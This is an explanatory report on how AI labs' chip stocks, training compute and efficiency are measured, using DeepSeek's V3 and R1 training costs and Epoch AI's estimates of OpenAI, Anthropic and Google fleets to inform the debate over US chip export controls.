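# Compute Stocks and Training Efficiency: What Explains Frontier AI Models, and What It Means for Chip Export Controls

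## What are compute stock, training compute and efficiency?

Compute is the AI industry's word for processing power. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, make large language models by running huge numbers of calculations on specialised chips. They then need more chips to run the models for users. Models have become more capable as developers have used more compute to train them. They have also become more capable for the same amount of compute, because researchers keep finding better model designs, data and training methods.

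Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, expecting that labs with fewer chips will build weaker models. Chinese labs have far fewer chips than the leading American labs, but they have stayed within months of the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date. Whether that counts against the controls depends on how much of a model's quality comes from hardware and how much from using hardware well. Much of the public argument goes wrong because people confuse the chips a lab has with the arithmetic used to train one model, or confuse either of these with its price.

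### Chips, runs and dollars

A lab's compute stock is all the AI chips it can use at a given time, whether owned or rented. Ownership is a poor measure of this stock. According to *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, while Google owns many chips that its lab, Google DeepMind, can't use because Google rents them out or uses them for other purposes. Sales figures are also a poor measure, because a chip may sit unused for months after leaving the factory until a data centre is ready for it.

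Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a single model, where one FLOP is one addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, in operations per second. By convention, training compute includes only the operations used "to train the final version of the system" (Epoch AI, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*). It excludes experiment compute, which is used for abandoned runs, small trials and tests of ideas.

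Both compute stock and training compute can be expressed in dollars. A lab that rents 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each spends about $350 million a year. If it trains its next model on 2,000 of those chips for 35 days, the run uses about 1.7 million chip-hours and costs about $3.4 million, roughly a hundredth of the annual bill. The widely quoted $5.6 million for DeepSeek's V3 model is the cost of a training run.

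People also confuse stocks with flows. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the flow, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the stock, the accumulated total, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. These estimates are compatible because they measure different things and the second covers a longer period, which includes the 2023 surge in purchases. Training compute for frontier language models has grown faster than either, about fivefold a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, because developers used more chips for each run, ran them for longer and bought better ones. Training costs rose only 3.5-fold a year because a dollar buys more computation each year.

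Yearly spending is also a flow, so dividing it by a year-end stock gives a misleading price per chip-hour. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and ended the year with the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, a central estimate in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Dividing that spending by the hours those chips would run in a full year gives about $1.07 per chip-hour, half of what an H100 rented for in 2024. This figure is too low because OpenAI began the year with only about 384,000 H100-equivalents, so most of the chips were in use for only part of the year.

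### Counting one training run two ways

Someone who knows the hardware can work out training compute from this identity:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × MFU × seconds

The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's specifications. No training run reaches it, because chips wait for data from memory, for other chips and for restarts after failures. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of peak arithmetic that does useful work on the model. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, computes it as the model's observed FLOP/s divided by the combined peak FLOP/s of all the chips. Engineers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, and the usual definition doesn't count the second calculation as useful work.

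*DES-LOC* (2025), a paper on training with less communication between machines, rearranges the identity to calculate how long a job will take. The arithmetic is simple either way, but outsiders mostly have to guess the MFU. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, but actual values can fall well outside that range. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports 56% for a run on 128 H100s, which achieved 558 trillion operations per second per chip against a peak of 989 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pretraining on Nvidia's newer B300 chips when the run was going smoothly, and 18% when the average includes the slow minutes after each restart. Assuming 40% for that run would overestimate its training compute by more than a factor of two.

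A respectable estimate of training compute can involve a lot of guessing, as one of Epoch AI's worked examples shows. In 2020, OpenAI said that an image model had taken roughly 2,500 days of work by a V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch assumed that the training used 16-bit numbers, which gives a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, and that utilization was 30%. This gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The second method needs no knowledge of the hardware:

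training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a word or a piece of one. The rule that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much compute, or 4 FLOP, bringing the total to 6.

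The rule leaves out some work, chiefly the part of the attention mechanism (the step that relates each token to the others) whose computation grows with the length of the text. This part was about 2% of the total for the Beam model's pretraining. It can matter for very long documents, and *CCL-Bench 1.0* adds a separate term for it. The rule also excludes embeddings, the lookup tables that turn tokens into numbers, because a lookup involves almost no arithmetic. The rule gives a close estimate for the original Transformer of 2017, the ancestor of today's language models. Six times its roughly 150 million non-embedding parameters, times 7.5 billion tokens, is 6.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Epoch got 6.97 × 10¹⁸ by adding up the model's operations layer by layer.

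Suppose the imaginary lab trains a new model with 40 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Using the model's size and data, the training compute is 6 × 40 billion × 10 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The hardware calculation gives the same result if the lab runs 2,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each (an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, rounded up) at an MFU of 40% for 3 million seconds, which is just under 35 days.

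The two estimates agree because the assumed MFU of 40% is right. An outsider who had only the hardware details and tried MFUs from 30% to 50% would get estimates from 1.8 to 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. Because of this uncertainty, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when a developer has published enough details. Someone with the details for both methods can solve for the MFU.

### Active parameters, and the phases of a model's life

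The rule counts only active parameters because many current models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks (the experts) and send each token through only a few of them. Some model names give both sizes. Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B, one of the models on SemiAnalysis's list of benchmarks, has 397 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active ones. Using the total in the rule would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 23. The total still matters for memory, because every expert has to be stored in some chip's memory whether or not the next token uses it.

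Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks such as math problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to use the kinds of approaches that scored well. Inference means running a model to produce output, mainly for users.

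Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference because the model has to generate all those attempts. Generating text requires only the forward pass, about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. The rule of six therefore fits pretraining well but undercounts reinforcement learning unless the generated text is added, including the attempts that training discards. Published totals may omit this phase entirely. Epoch AI's database puts fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, in a separate column.

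### H100-equivalents

Fleets contain many kinds of chip, so analysts usually add them up in H100-equivalents, or H100e. They divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, and multiply by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e, and one Nvidia GB200 is 2.53. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* justifies this choice on the grounds that the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024 and that the major labs now widely use 8-bit numbers. Arithmetic with shorter numbers is faster but has more rounding error. An H100 is half as fast in the 16-bit format that engineers often use as the baseline for MFU, so multiplying its 8-bit peak by a 16-bit MFU gives twice its actual speed.

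Epoch AI calls H100e "an imperfect proxy", and it is a bad one for inference. JAX's *All About Rooflines*, a guide for engineers, describes three limits on a chip: how fast it does arithmetic, how fast it moves data, and how much memory it has. H100e measures the first. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, arithmetic speed is usually what limits training, while inference is more often limited by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory.

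To produce one token for one user, the chip must read every active parameter from memory, and it does about two operations with each one. If each parameter takes up one byte, an H100 running at its full 8-bit speed would need nearly 1,000 terabytes of parameters every second, but its memory supplies only a few. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can then use each parameter it reads for all of them, but memory speed still limits the arithmetic much of the time.

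So chips with the same H100e can differ greatly in practice. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and counts as 1.00, although it has 76% more memory, by Epoch AI's figures. The H20, which Nvidia designed to stay under US limits on sales to China, has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth. A hundred thousand H20s count as about 15,000 H100e, but *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, rates the H20 as arguably better than an H100 at serving models.

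H100e can understate American as well as Chinese capacity. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), from Epoch, proposes an alternative index based on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Nexithon Technologies' summary of that work, *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), rates Nvidia's GB300 at roughly 25 times an H100 for the long, tool-using tasks that AI agents do, against 2.5 times in 8-bit arithmetic. Part of the gain comes from connecting GB300s in groups of 72, since the same chips in groups of eight manage only about half as much each. American labs have far more GB300s than Chinese labs do. H100e is a fair first measure of what each side can train, but it can misstate how many users each side can serve by a factor of ten, to either side's disadvantage.

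### Where efficiency enters

Infrastructure efficiency is the useful computation a lab gets per chip-hour. MFU is its best-known measure, but the two can move in opposite directions. For example, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles a chip's peak throughput. If a lab makes this switch and its MFU falls from 40% of the old peak to 30% of the new one, its chips do 50% more useful work. Infrastructure efficiency also depends on failure recovery and scheduling, since an idle chip costs as much to rent as a busy one.

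Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a lab gets per unit of training compute, and it depends on the model's architecture, data and training method. If a second lab matches the imaginary model with 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the original amount, its algorithmic efficiency is three times as high. Researchers call this a compute-equivalent gain of three. Effective compute puts the two models on one scale by multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency relative to a fixed reference. If the reference is the first lab's methods, both models have an effective compute of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

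The whole chain then reads:

effective compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × MFU × seconds × algorithmic efficiency

Infrastructure efficiency affects the middle of this line and algorithmic efficiency affects the end. Because the terms multiply, modest gains in each compound quickly. If the second lab also raises its MFU from 40% to 60%, 2,000 chips finish the job in under eight days instead of 35. Improving one term can also worsen another. A mixture-of-experts design that cuts the FLOP per token tenfold but halves the MFU still makes training five times faster on the same chips, provided the model learns as well from each token.

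The last step, from effective compute to capability, yields much smaller gains. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's prediction error fell as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05 when the developer divided the compute well between model size and data. At that rate, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%. A small difference in quality between two models can therefore reflect a large difference in effective compute.

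Suppose one lab's best model has thirty times the effective compute of another's, and the first lab used ten times as many equally fast chips for the same length of time. The remaining factor of three is efficiency. If the second lab got the same chips tomorrow, that factor of three would still separate the two models. Over several years, the effects of chips and efficiency are harder to separate, because labs also use chips to run the experiments in which researchers find better algorithms. Some of the first lab's threefold advantage may have come from its larger stock. Explaining why two labs got different results therefore requires asking how much of the difference would remain if their chips were equal, and for how long they would have to have been equal.

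## What did DeepSeek's $5.6 million training run show?

DeepSeek is an AI lab in Hangzhou that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023. It released the language model V3 in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 trained further with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. R1 scored about as well as o1, the reasoning model OpenAI was then selling. Within a week of R1's release, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day. Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Washington think tank CSIS, recounted both events in *DeepSeek* (2025), his testimony to Congress.

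What alarmed investors was a price. DeepSeek had apparently trained V3 for $5.6 million, while American labs were raising billions.

### What the $5.6 million covers

The $5.6 million figure comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The lab trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 55 days, at 3.7 days per trillion. DeepSeek then trained the model to handle longer texts and used very little computing time on post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a text predictor into an assistant. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, so the result is not a record of what it spent. Buying the chips would have cost tens of millions of dollars, according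 to the Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence*.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1 fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 training | 41,000 | $82,000 |

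DeepSeek acknowledged the main omission from the total, which is the cost of "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a model to see what it contributes. The total also leaves out salaries and the cost of running the model for users, and it appears to omit part of the cost of post-training. DeepSeek trained V3 to reason partly by distillation from a model in the R1 series, but the table lists only 5,000 GPU hours for post-training. That is about a twentieth of what the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took, so the table is very unlikely to include the cost of making the R1-series model. Allen mistakenly told Congress that the figure left out post-training altogether, when it includes $10,000 for it.

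Many people suspected that DeepSeek had understated the cost. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* tested this with the two methods for counting training compute. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Multiplying six by 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To do that much work in the reported hours, the chips had to run at about 23% of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the format DeepSeek mostly used. That rate is unremarkable, since it equals about 46% of the 16-bit peak, which is within the usual range for large runs. Epoch AI found no sign of underreporting and thought the run was, if anything, rather expensive for a model of this design.

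The check shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other. Outsiders can count V3's parameters because DeepSeek published the model, but they cannot verify the number of training tokens. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, pointed this out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, but still accepted the $5.6 million figure.

### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 until September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek reported using 147,000 H800 chip-hours, which would cost $294,000 at the same assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Most of those hours went to training R1-Zero, an intermediate model made by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, which took 512 chips about 198 hours. Training R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same chips, and creating the fine-tuning data took another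 5,000 chip-hours.

The $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for training R1 excludes the cost of training V3, which brings the total to about $5.9 million. It also leaves out earlier experiments, which DeepSeek says it ran on older A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model. Headlines such as The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* encouraged readers to compare the R1 figure with the whole cost of a rival's model, although the article itself noted that V3 was extra.

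The disclosure also suggests that earlier outside estimates of R1's cost were too high. Epoch AI had estimated that the first phase of reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP and that R1's training on top of V3 cost about $1 million, but warned that it had to guess how many attempts the model made at each step. If the disclosed hours are right, its compute estimate was far too high. At the peak speed Epoch AI assumed for an H800, 101,000 hours could supply at most 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and at V3's utilization they would supply about 1.3 × 10²³. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, had claimed that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's compute because disclosing it would show that the company had more chips than its story suggested. The figure DeepSeek later disclosed, if accurate, was 512 chips for under two weeks.

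### Llama 3.1 and o1

Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, eleven times V3's total and on chips with faster links between them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) judges Llama's performance comparable to V3's or worse. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, eleven times as many as V3, so much of the saving may come from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which other labs were using too. Llama is often used for comparison because Meta published its training hours, but it wasn't necessarily the most efficient model an American lab could train at the time.

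R1 and o1 are closer in capability, but the evidence for comparing their compute is much weaker. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1, including V3, and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The tenfold gap depends on the o1 figure, which Epoch AI calls a "speculative guesstimate". Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the reasoning phase, but OpenAI has confirmed neither. The two models also weren't quite equal in capability. o1 scored higher on six of the eleven benchmarks for which DeepSeek reported results for both. They were nearly level on competition mathematics, but on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, o1 scored 47% and R1 30%.

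The gap in price to users was even bigger, at $2.20 per million output tokens for R1 and $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributed most of that gap to OpenAI's profit margin, so it is weak evidence of what either lab spent on training.

Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model that many programmers preferred at the time, was trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, again about eleven times as much as V3. Epoch AI inferred this number from Sonnet's benchmark scores, which required assuming how much capability a lab gets from its compute, so the number can't be used to measure V3's efficiency.

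### The rest of the chips

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, of which about 10,000 were H800s, about 10,000 were H100s, and the rest were H20s. DeepSeek shared these with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. They estimated the cost at about $1.6 billion for the servers and another $944 million to operate them.

The public version of the analysis doesn't show how SemiAnalysis got these numbers. It refers readers to the firm's proprietary model of the chip market, and Allen describes the sources as anonymous people in the industry. It is also unclear whether all 30,000 H20s had arrived, since Patel and colleagues mention orders for many more. People who had no count of their own then repeated the estimate. Amodei, who had earlier told interviewers that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, a claim he corrected, repeated the estimate with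 the warning that "we can't be certain it is true". Allen repeated it to Congress and attributed it to SemiAnalysis.

The 10,000 H100s are the most doubtful part, because Nvidia could never legally sell that chip in China. Allen observed that DeepSeek would have a motive to hide them, and he had heard from industry sources that large-scale smuggling was under way by early 2024. Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied with the export rules. V3's design fits the official account, since many of its engineering tricks make the most sense on chips with slow connections. This is good evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, but it doesn't show what other chips the company had.

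The $5.6 million was a small part of DeepSeek's computing costs under any of the following assumptions about how many chips it had. Fifty thousand chips supply 438 million chip-hours in a year, and V3 used 2.788 million, or about 0.6%. That total overstates what DeepSeek could have used for training, because H20s are slow at arithmetic. Counted in H100-equivalents, the fleet comes to about 24,500, and V3's share rises to 1.3%. If DeepSeek had only the 10,000 H800s, the share is about 3%. If it had only the 2,048 chips in V3's cluster, the run would still have used only 16% of their chip-hours for the year. V3's share is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than twenty.

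### A break with compute, or a point on the trend?

Many commentators took V3 as proof that frontier models no longer needed huge numbers of chips, but more careful writers made narrower claims. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that Chinese engineers were finding ways to use limited computing power more efficiently, and that the controls might be speeding this up. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* treats V3 as a sign that models would keep improving for a while even if compute stopped growing. Both claims are compatible with compute still mattering, and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, thought it did. He said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

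Amodei argued that V3 cost about what one should have expected, and that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best". He guessed that better algorithms, engineering and hardware were together cutting the cost of training a model of a given quality about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, for "a few $10M's", so on that trend an equally good model should by then have cost a quarter to a third as much. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about a factor of two in compute, so it would have been normal for V3 to cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet.

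Amodei was defending both his company and the chip controls he supports, and two of his inputs were his own judgement, so the calculation is worth redoing. If Sonnet cost $30 million, it cost 5.4 times as much as V3's $5.6 million, slightly short of the six to eight times that his method predicts. If V3 was really as good as Sonnet, the prediction falls to three or four times, and V3 beats the trend by a factor of less than two. The result depends more on his assumed fourfold annual gain. A 2020 paper by Amodei's team found a gain of only 1.68-fold a year from algorithms alone. At that rate for a full year, with no allowance for quality, V3 would have cost about a third of what the trend predicts, or a fifth if Sonnet cost $50 million.

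So V3 may have been ahead of the trend by a small multiple or slightly behind it. Either result is far from the hundredfold saving that people inferred by comparing $6 million with the billions that American labs were raising. Others who looked at the costs reached conclusions similar to Amodei's. Tim Fist of IFP told the same congressional committee as Allen that V3 "wasn't too far off the overall cost-efficiency trend". Epoch AI thought DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in efficiency. Allen compared DeepSeek's January 2025 models to the best American ones of summer 2024.

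The figures support the trend reading, but not conclusively. American labs may well have reached similar costs in private, and Allen says they already knew some of DeepSeek's methods, but they didn't publish the runs that would prove it. DeepSeek was the first to show this combination of price and performance publicly, as Amodei and SemiAnalysis both acknowledged. It did so on a cluster that many labs could have afforded. This is strong evidence of its engineers' skill, but only weak evidence about how many chips a lab needs, because the $5.6 million excludes the hardware used for the experiments that led to V3.

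Amodei also predicted that labs would spend any savings on training better models instead of buying fewer chips. DeepSeek's next generation of models fits this prediction. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a small model, V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens, which works out to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a quarter less compute than V3 used, yet DeepSeek reports that the V4-Flash base model beats the base model of V3.2, V3's successor, on most benchmarks. The larger V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, which works out to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as much as V3. DeepSeek still places V4-Pro three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning.

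### What DeepSeek has disclosed about V4

DeepSeek included a table of V3's training chip-hours and dollar costs in the introduction to its technical report. The introduction to the V4 report has no such table, so outsiders have to estimate the compute from model size and token counts. If V4-Pro's pretraining had run on H800s as efficiently as V3's, it would have taken about 7.9 million chip-hours, costing about $16 million at $2 per chip-hour. This estimate is rough because both the chips and their utilization may have changed. It also omits post-training, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one.

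DeepSeek said that it never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint while pretraining V3. For V4, however, ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* links the company's efforts to use Chinese-made chips to a probable failed training run that delayed the model by months. An estimate based on the finished model's parameters and tokens would leave out any chip-hours lost in a failed run.

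## How do outsiders estimate how much compute a lab has?

No leading lab publishes a list of its chips. OpenAI comes closest, having disclosed the electrical power of its data centres at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. For the other labs, outsiders estimate compute from chipmakers' accounts, leaked cloud bills, building permits and satellite photographs.

Most of the public numbers come from one group, Epoch AI, which maintains datasets of chip sales, chip owners, chip users and data centres. The datasets share inputs, so an error in the sales figures carries through to the ownership figures and, for some labs, to the user figures. Agreement between two of these datasets is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate research groups.

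### Chip sales

The method with the widest coverage estimates how many chips were sold by dividing the seller's revenue by the average chip price. Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter, and analysts and journalists report roughly what its chips cost. If a chipmaker earned $30 billion from a chip with an average price of $30,000, it shipped about a million of them. Prices are the uncertain part of this calculation, since the largest buyers pay less than the average customer.

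Epoch AI then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia has repeatedly said that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from a few giant cloud and internet companies, and analysts estimated that Microsoft alone provided about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024. Data-centre products made up about 88% of total revenue, so Microsoft bought about 21% of them. The same calculation gives Meta about 11%. Epoch AI checked these shares against each company's capital spending. If Meta had still bought only 11% in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a smaller part of its capital spending than in 2024, even though Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%, which is sensible but still a judgement.

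Estimates based on sales records count all the chips that companies have bought, including those not yet installed. Chipmakers book a sale when the hardware reaches its first customer, often a firm that assembles servers. Installation took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in early 2025, and overheating racks delayed many of Nvidia's GB200s for months that year. Sales records also miss chips that smugglers bring into China.

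The gap between the chips a company owns and the chips its lab uses is clearest at Google. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025 and that about 69% of them, or 3.42 million, were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its AI computing serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half, since Google Cloud also runs them for business customers, and 57% of the other half. That averages to 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100e. Of these figures, only the fifty-fifty split comes from Google. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's compute. If that is right, adding the chips that serve DeepMind's users could easily push its share above half.

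### Electrical power

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert power into a number of chips, an analyst needs to know how much each chip draws. An H100 server draws 1,275 watts per chip, and Epoch AI adds 14% for networking and other equipment, bringing the total to about 1,450 watts. The newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts on the same basis but does the work of 2.53 H100s. At the end of 2025, 1.9 GW would therefore have powered 1.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e) if OpenAI had used only H100s, or 2.3 million if it had used only GB200s.

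The answer therefore depends on the mix of chips, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Epoch AI assumes that the mix OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold that year, with a delay of about one quarter for installation. It also raises the power figure a little, to 1.95 GW, because it thinks OpenAI's number is slightly more likely to be too low than too high. At the resulting average of about 890 H100e per megawatt, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

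It is also somewhat uncertain whether the 1.9 GW measures IT power, which goes to servers and network equipment, or the power of the whole facility, which includes cooling and electrical losses. A facility can need 10% to 70% more power than its IT equipment. If the figure covers the whole facility, OpenAI had only a little over a million H100e. Epoch AI gives this possibility a 10% chance, partly because technology companies usually quote IT power and partly because a million seems surprisingly low. The second reason relies on other evidence about how large the fleet should be, so the power estimate isn't fully independent of the spending estimate that Epoch AI uses to check it.

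### Cloud spending

A lab that rents its chips pays by the hour, so outsiders can estimate how many it has by dividing its spending by the rental price per chip. They need the rate of spending on the date in question, not the total for the year. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI used these totals to estimate the rate of spending at the end of 2025, then divided it by rental prices at the time to get 1.64 million H100e, with an interval from 1.14 to 2.41 million.

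The spending estimate is within 6% of the power estimate, and the two use different disclosures. The agreement is partly luck, since the same methods gave 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power for the end of 2024. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because they apply to a specific date and need fewer assumptions.

No power figure is available for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so the estimate relies on spending alone. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. If spending had grown smoothly, Anthropic would have been spending about $4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Epoch AI thought growth had probably been faster later in 2025, which implies a lower rate at the end of 2024, so it used $3.58 billion. It assumed a price of $1.95 an hour per H100e, slightly below the market rate for an H100, because Anthropic signs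 long contracts and rents many of Google's and Amazon's cheaper chips. At that price, one H100e costs $17,082 a year, so $3.58 billion pays for about 209,000.

The interval runs from 145,000 to 298,000 H100e, and much of its width comes from uncertainty about the rental price. The same budget would rent 272,000 H100e at $1.50 an hour and 163,000 at $2.50.

Cloud hosting also makes it harder to compare labs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to the labs' models through their own services. Anthropic pays for the chips that run its models on these services, so its spending already includes them. Epoch AI estimates that they made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models, and including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting, which is defensible but makes Anthropic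 look slightly closer to OpenAI in compute than it was.

### Satellite images and permits

Data centres are hard to hide because they produce so much heat. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, then counts the cooling units outside the buildings or on their roofs. It uses the number and size of a unit's fans to estimate how much heat the unit can remove, based on the specifications of hundreds of products. Analysts can then estimate the IT power from the total cooling capacity, and the number of chips from the IT power, once they know or guess which chips are inside. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in the site's permit.

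Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause much larger errors. Mistaking the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers produced an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings can be underestimated, because they can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside.

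The bigger weakness for measuring a lab's stock is that a photograph doesn't show who rents the site. Cloud companies often keep that secret, along with how much of the site each tenant rents. The database also covers only about 46% of the world's running AI compute as of 3 December 2026, with an uncertainty interval from 30% to 79%. The method works best for a company that fills a few huge sites, and the best example is SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. At the end of 2025, its two Colossus sites near Memphis held about 554,000 H100e, and SpaceX has disclosed much of what is in them.

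### Anthropic and a rival's memo

Epoch AI's power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2025 came from an OpenAI memo to investors, which estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. OpenAI may have had good sources, but a company raising money has a reason to make its competitor look small. Epoch AI allowed for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

It then had to guess the chip mix, since Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's. Trainium2 delivers about 754 H100e per megawatt and the rest of the fleet about 977. With Trainium2 using 52% of the power, the average is 865 and the total is 1.19 million H100e. The estimate depends less on this split than on the memo. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the total by only 15%.

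Data centers provide a check on Anthropic's compute that doesn't depend on OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. A site in Mississippi may add another 200,000. Anthropic also rented large numbers of Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, so a total of about a million is plausible. A figure far below a million is unlikely, but this evidence is too imprecise to distinguish 1.0 million from 1.4 million.

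### What a 90% interval covers

The intervals come from Monte Carlo simulation. Analysts give each uncertain input a range of values and say how likely each value is. A computer draws a value for every input at random, calculates the result and repeats this many times. The 90% interval excludes the lowest 5% and highest 5% of results.

OpenAI's interval covers rounding in the 1.9 GW figure, the possibility that this figure is facility power, and a range of installation delays, but not errors in the model's structure. For example, the estimate is too low if OpenAI received the newest chips well before Nvidia's other customers did, and only the range of installation delays accounts for any of that error. The interval also doesn't cover questions of definition, such as whether to count the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models.

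Many of the ranges rest on analysts' judgment. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's AI lab uses between 33% and 80% of Meta's chips, a range it calls "vibe-sy". It calls its range for DeepMind's share in 2024 "a fairly unprincipled guess". The "90%" attached to such an interval therefore describes how confident the analysts are. Nobody knows how often the true number falls inside these intervals, because labs rarely publish it.

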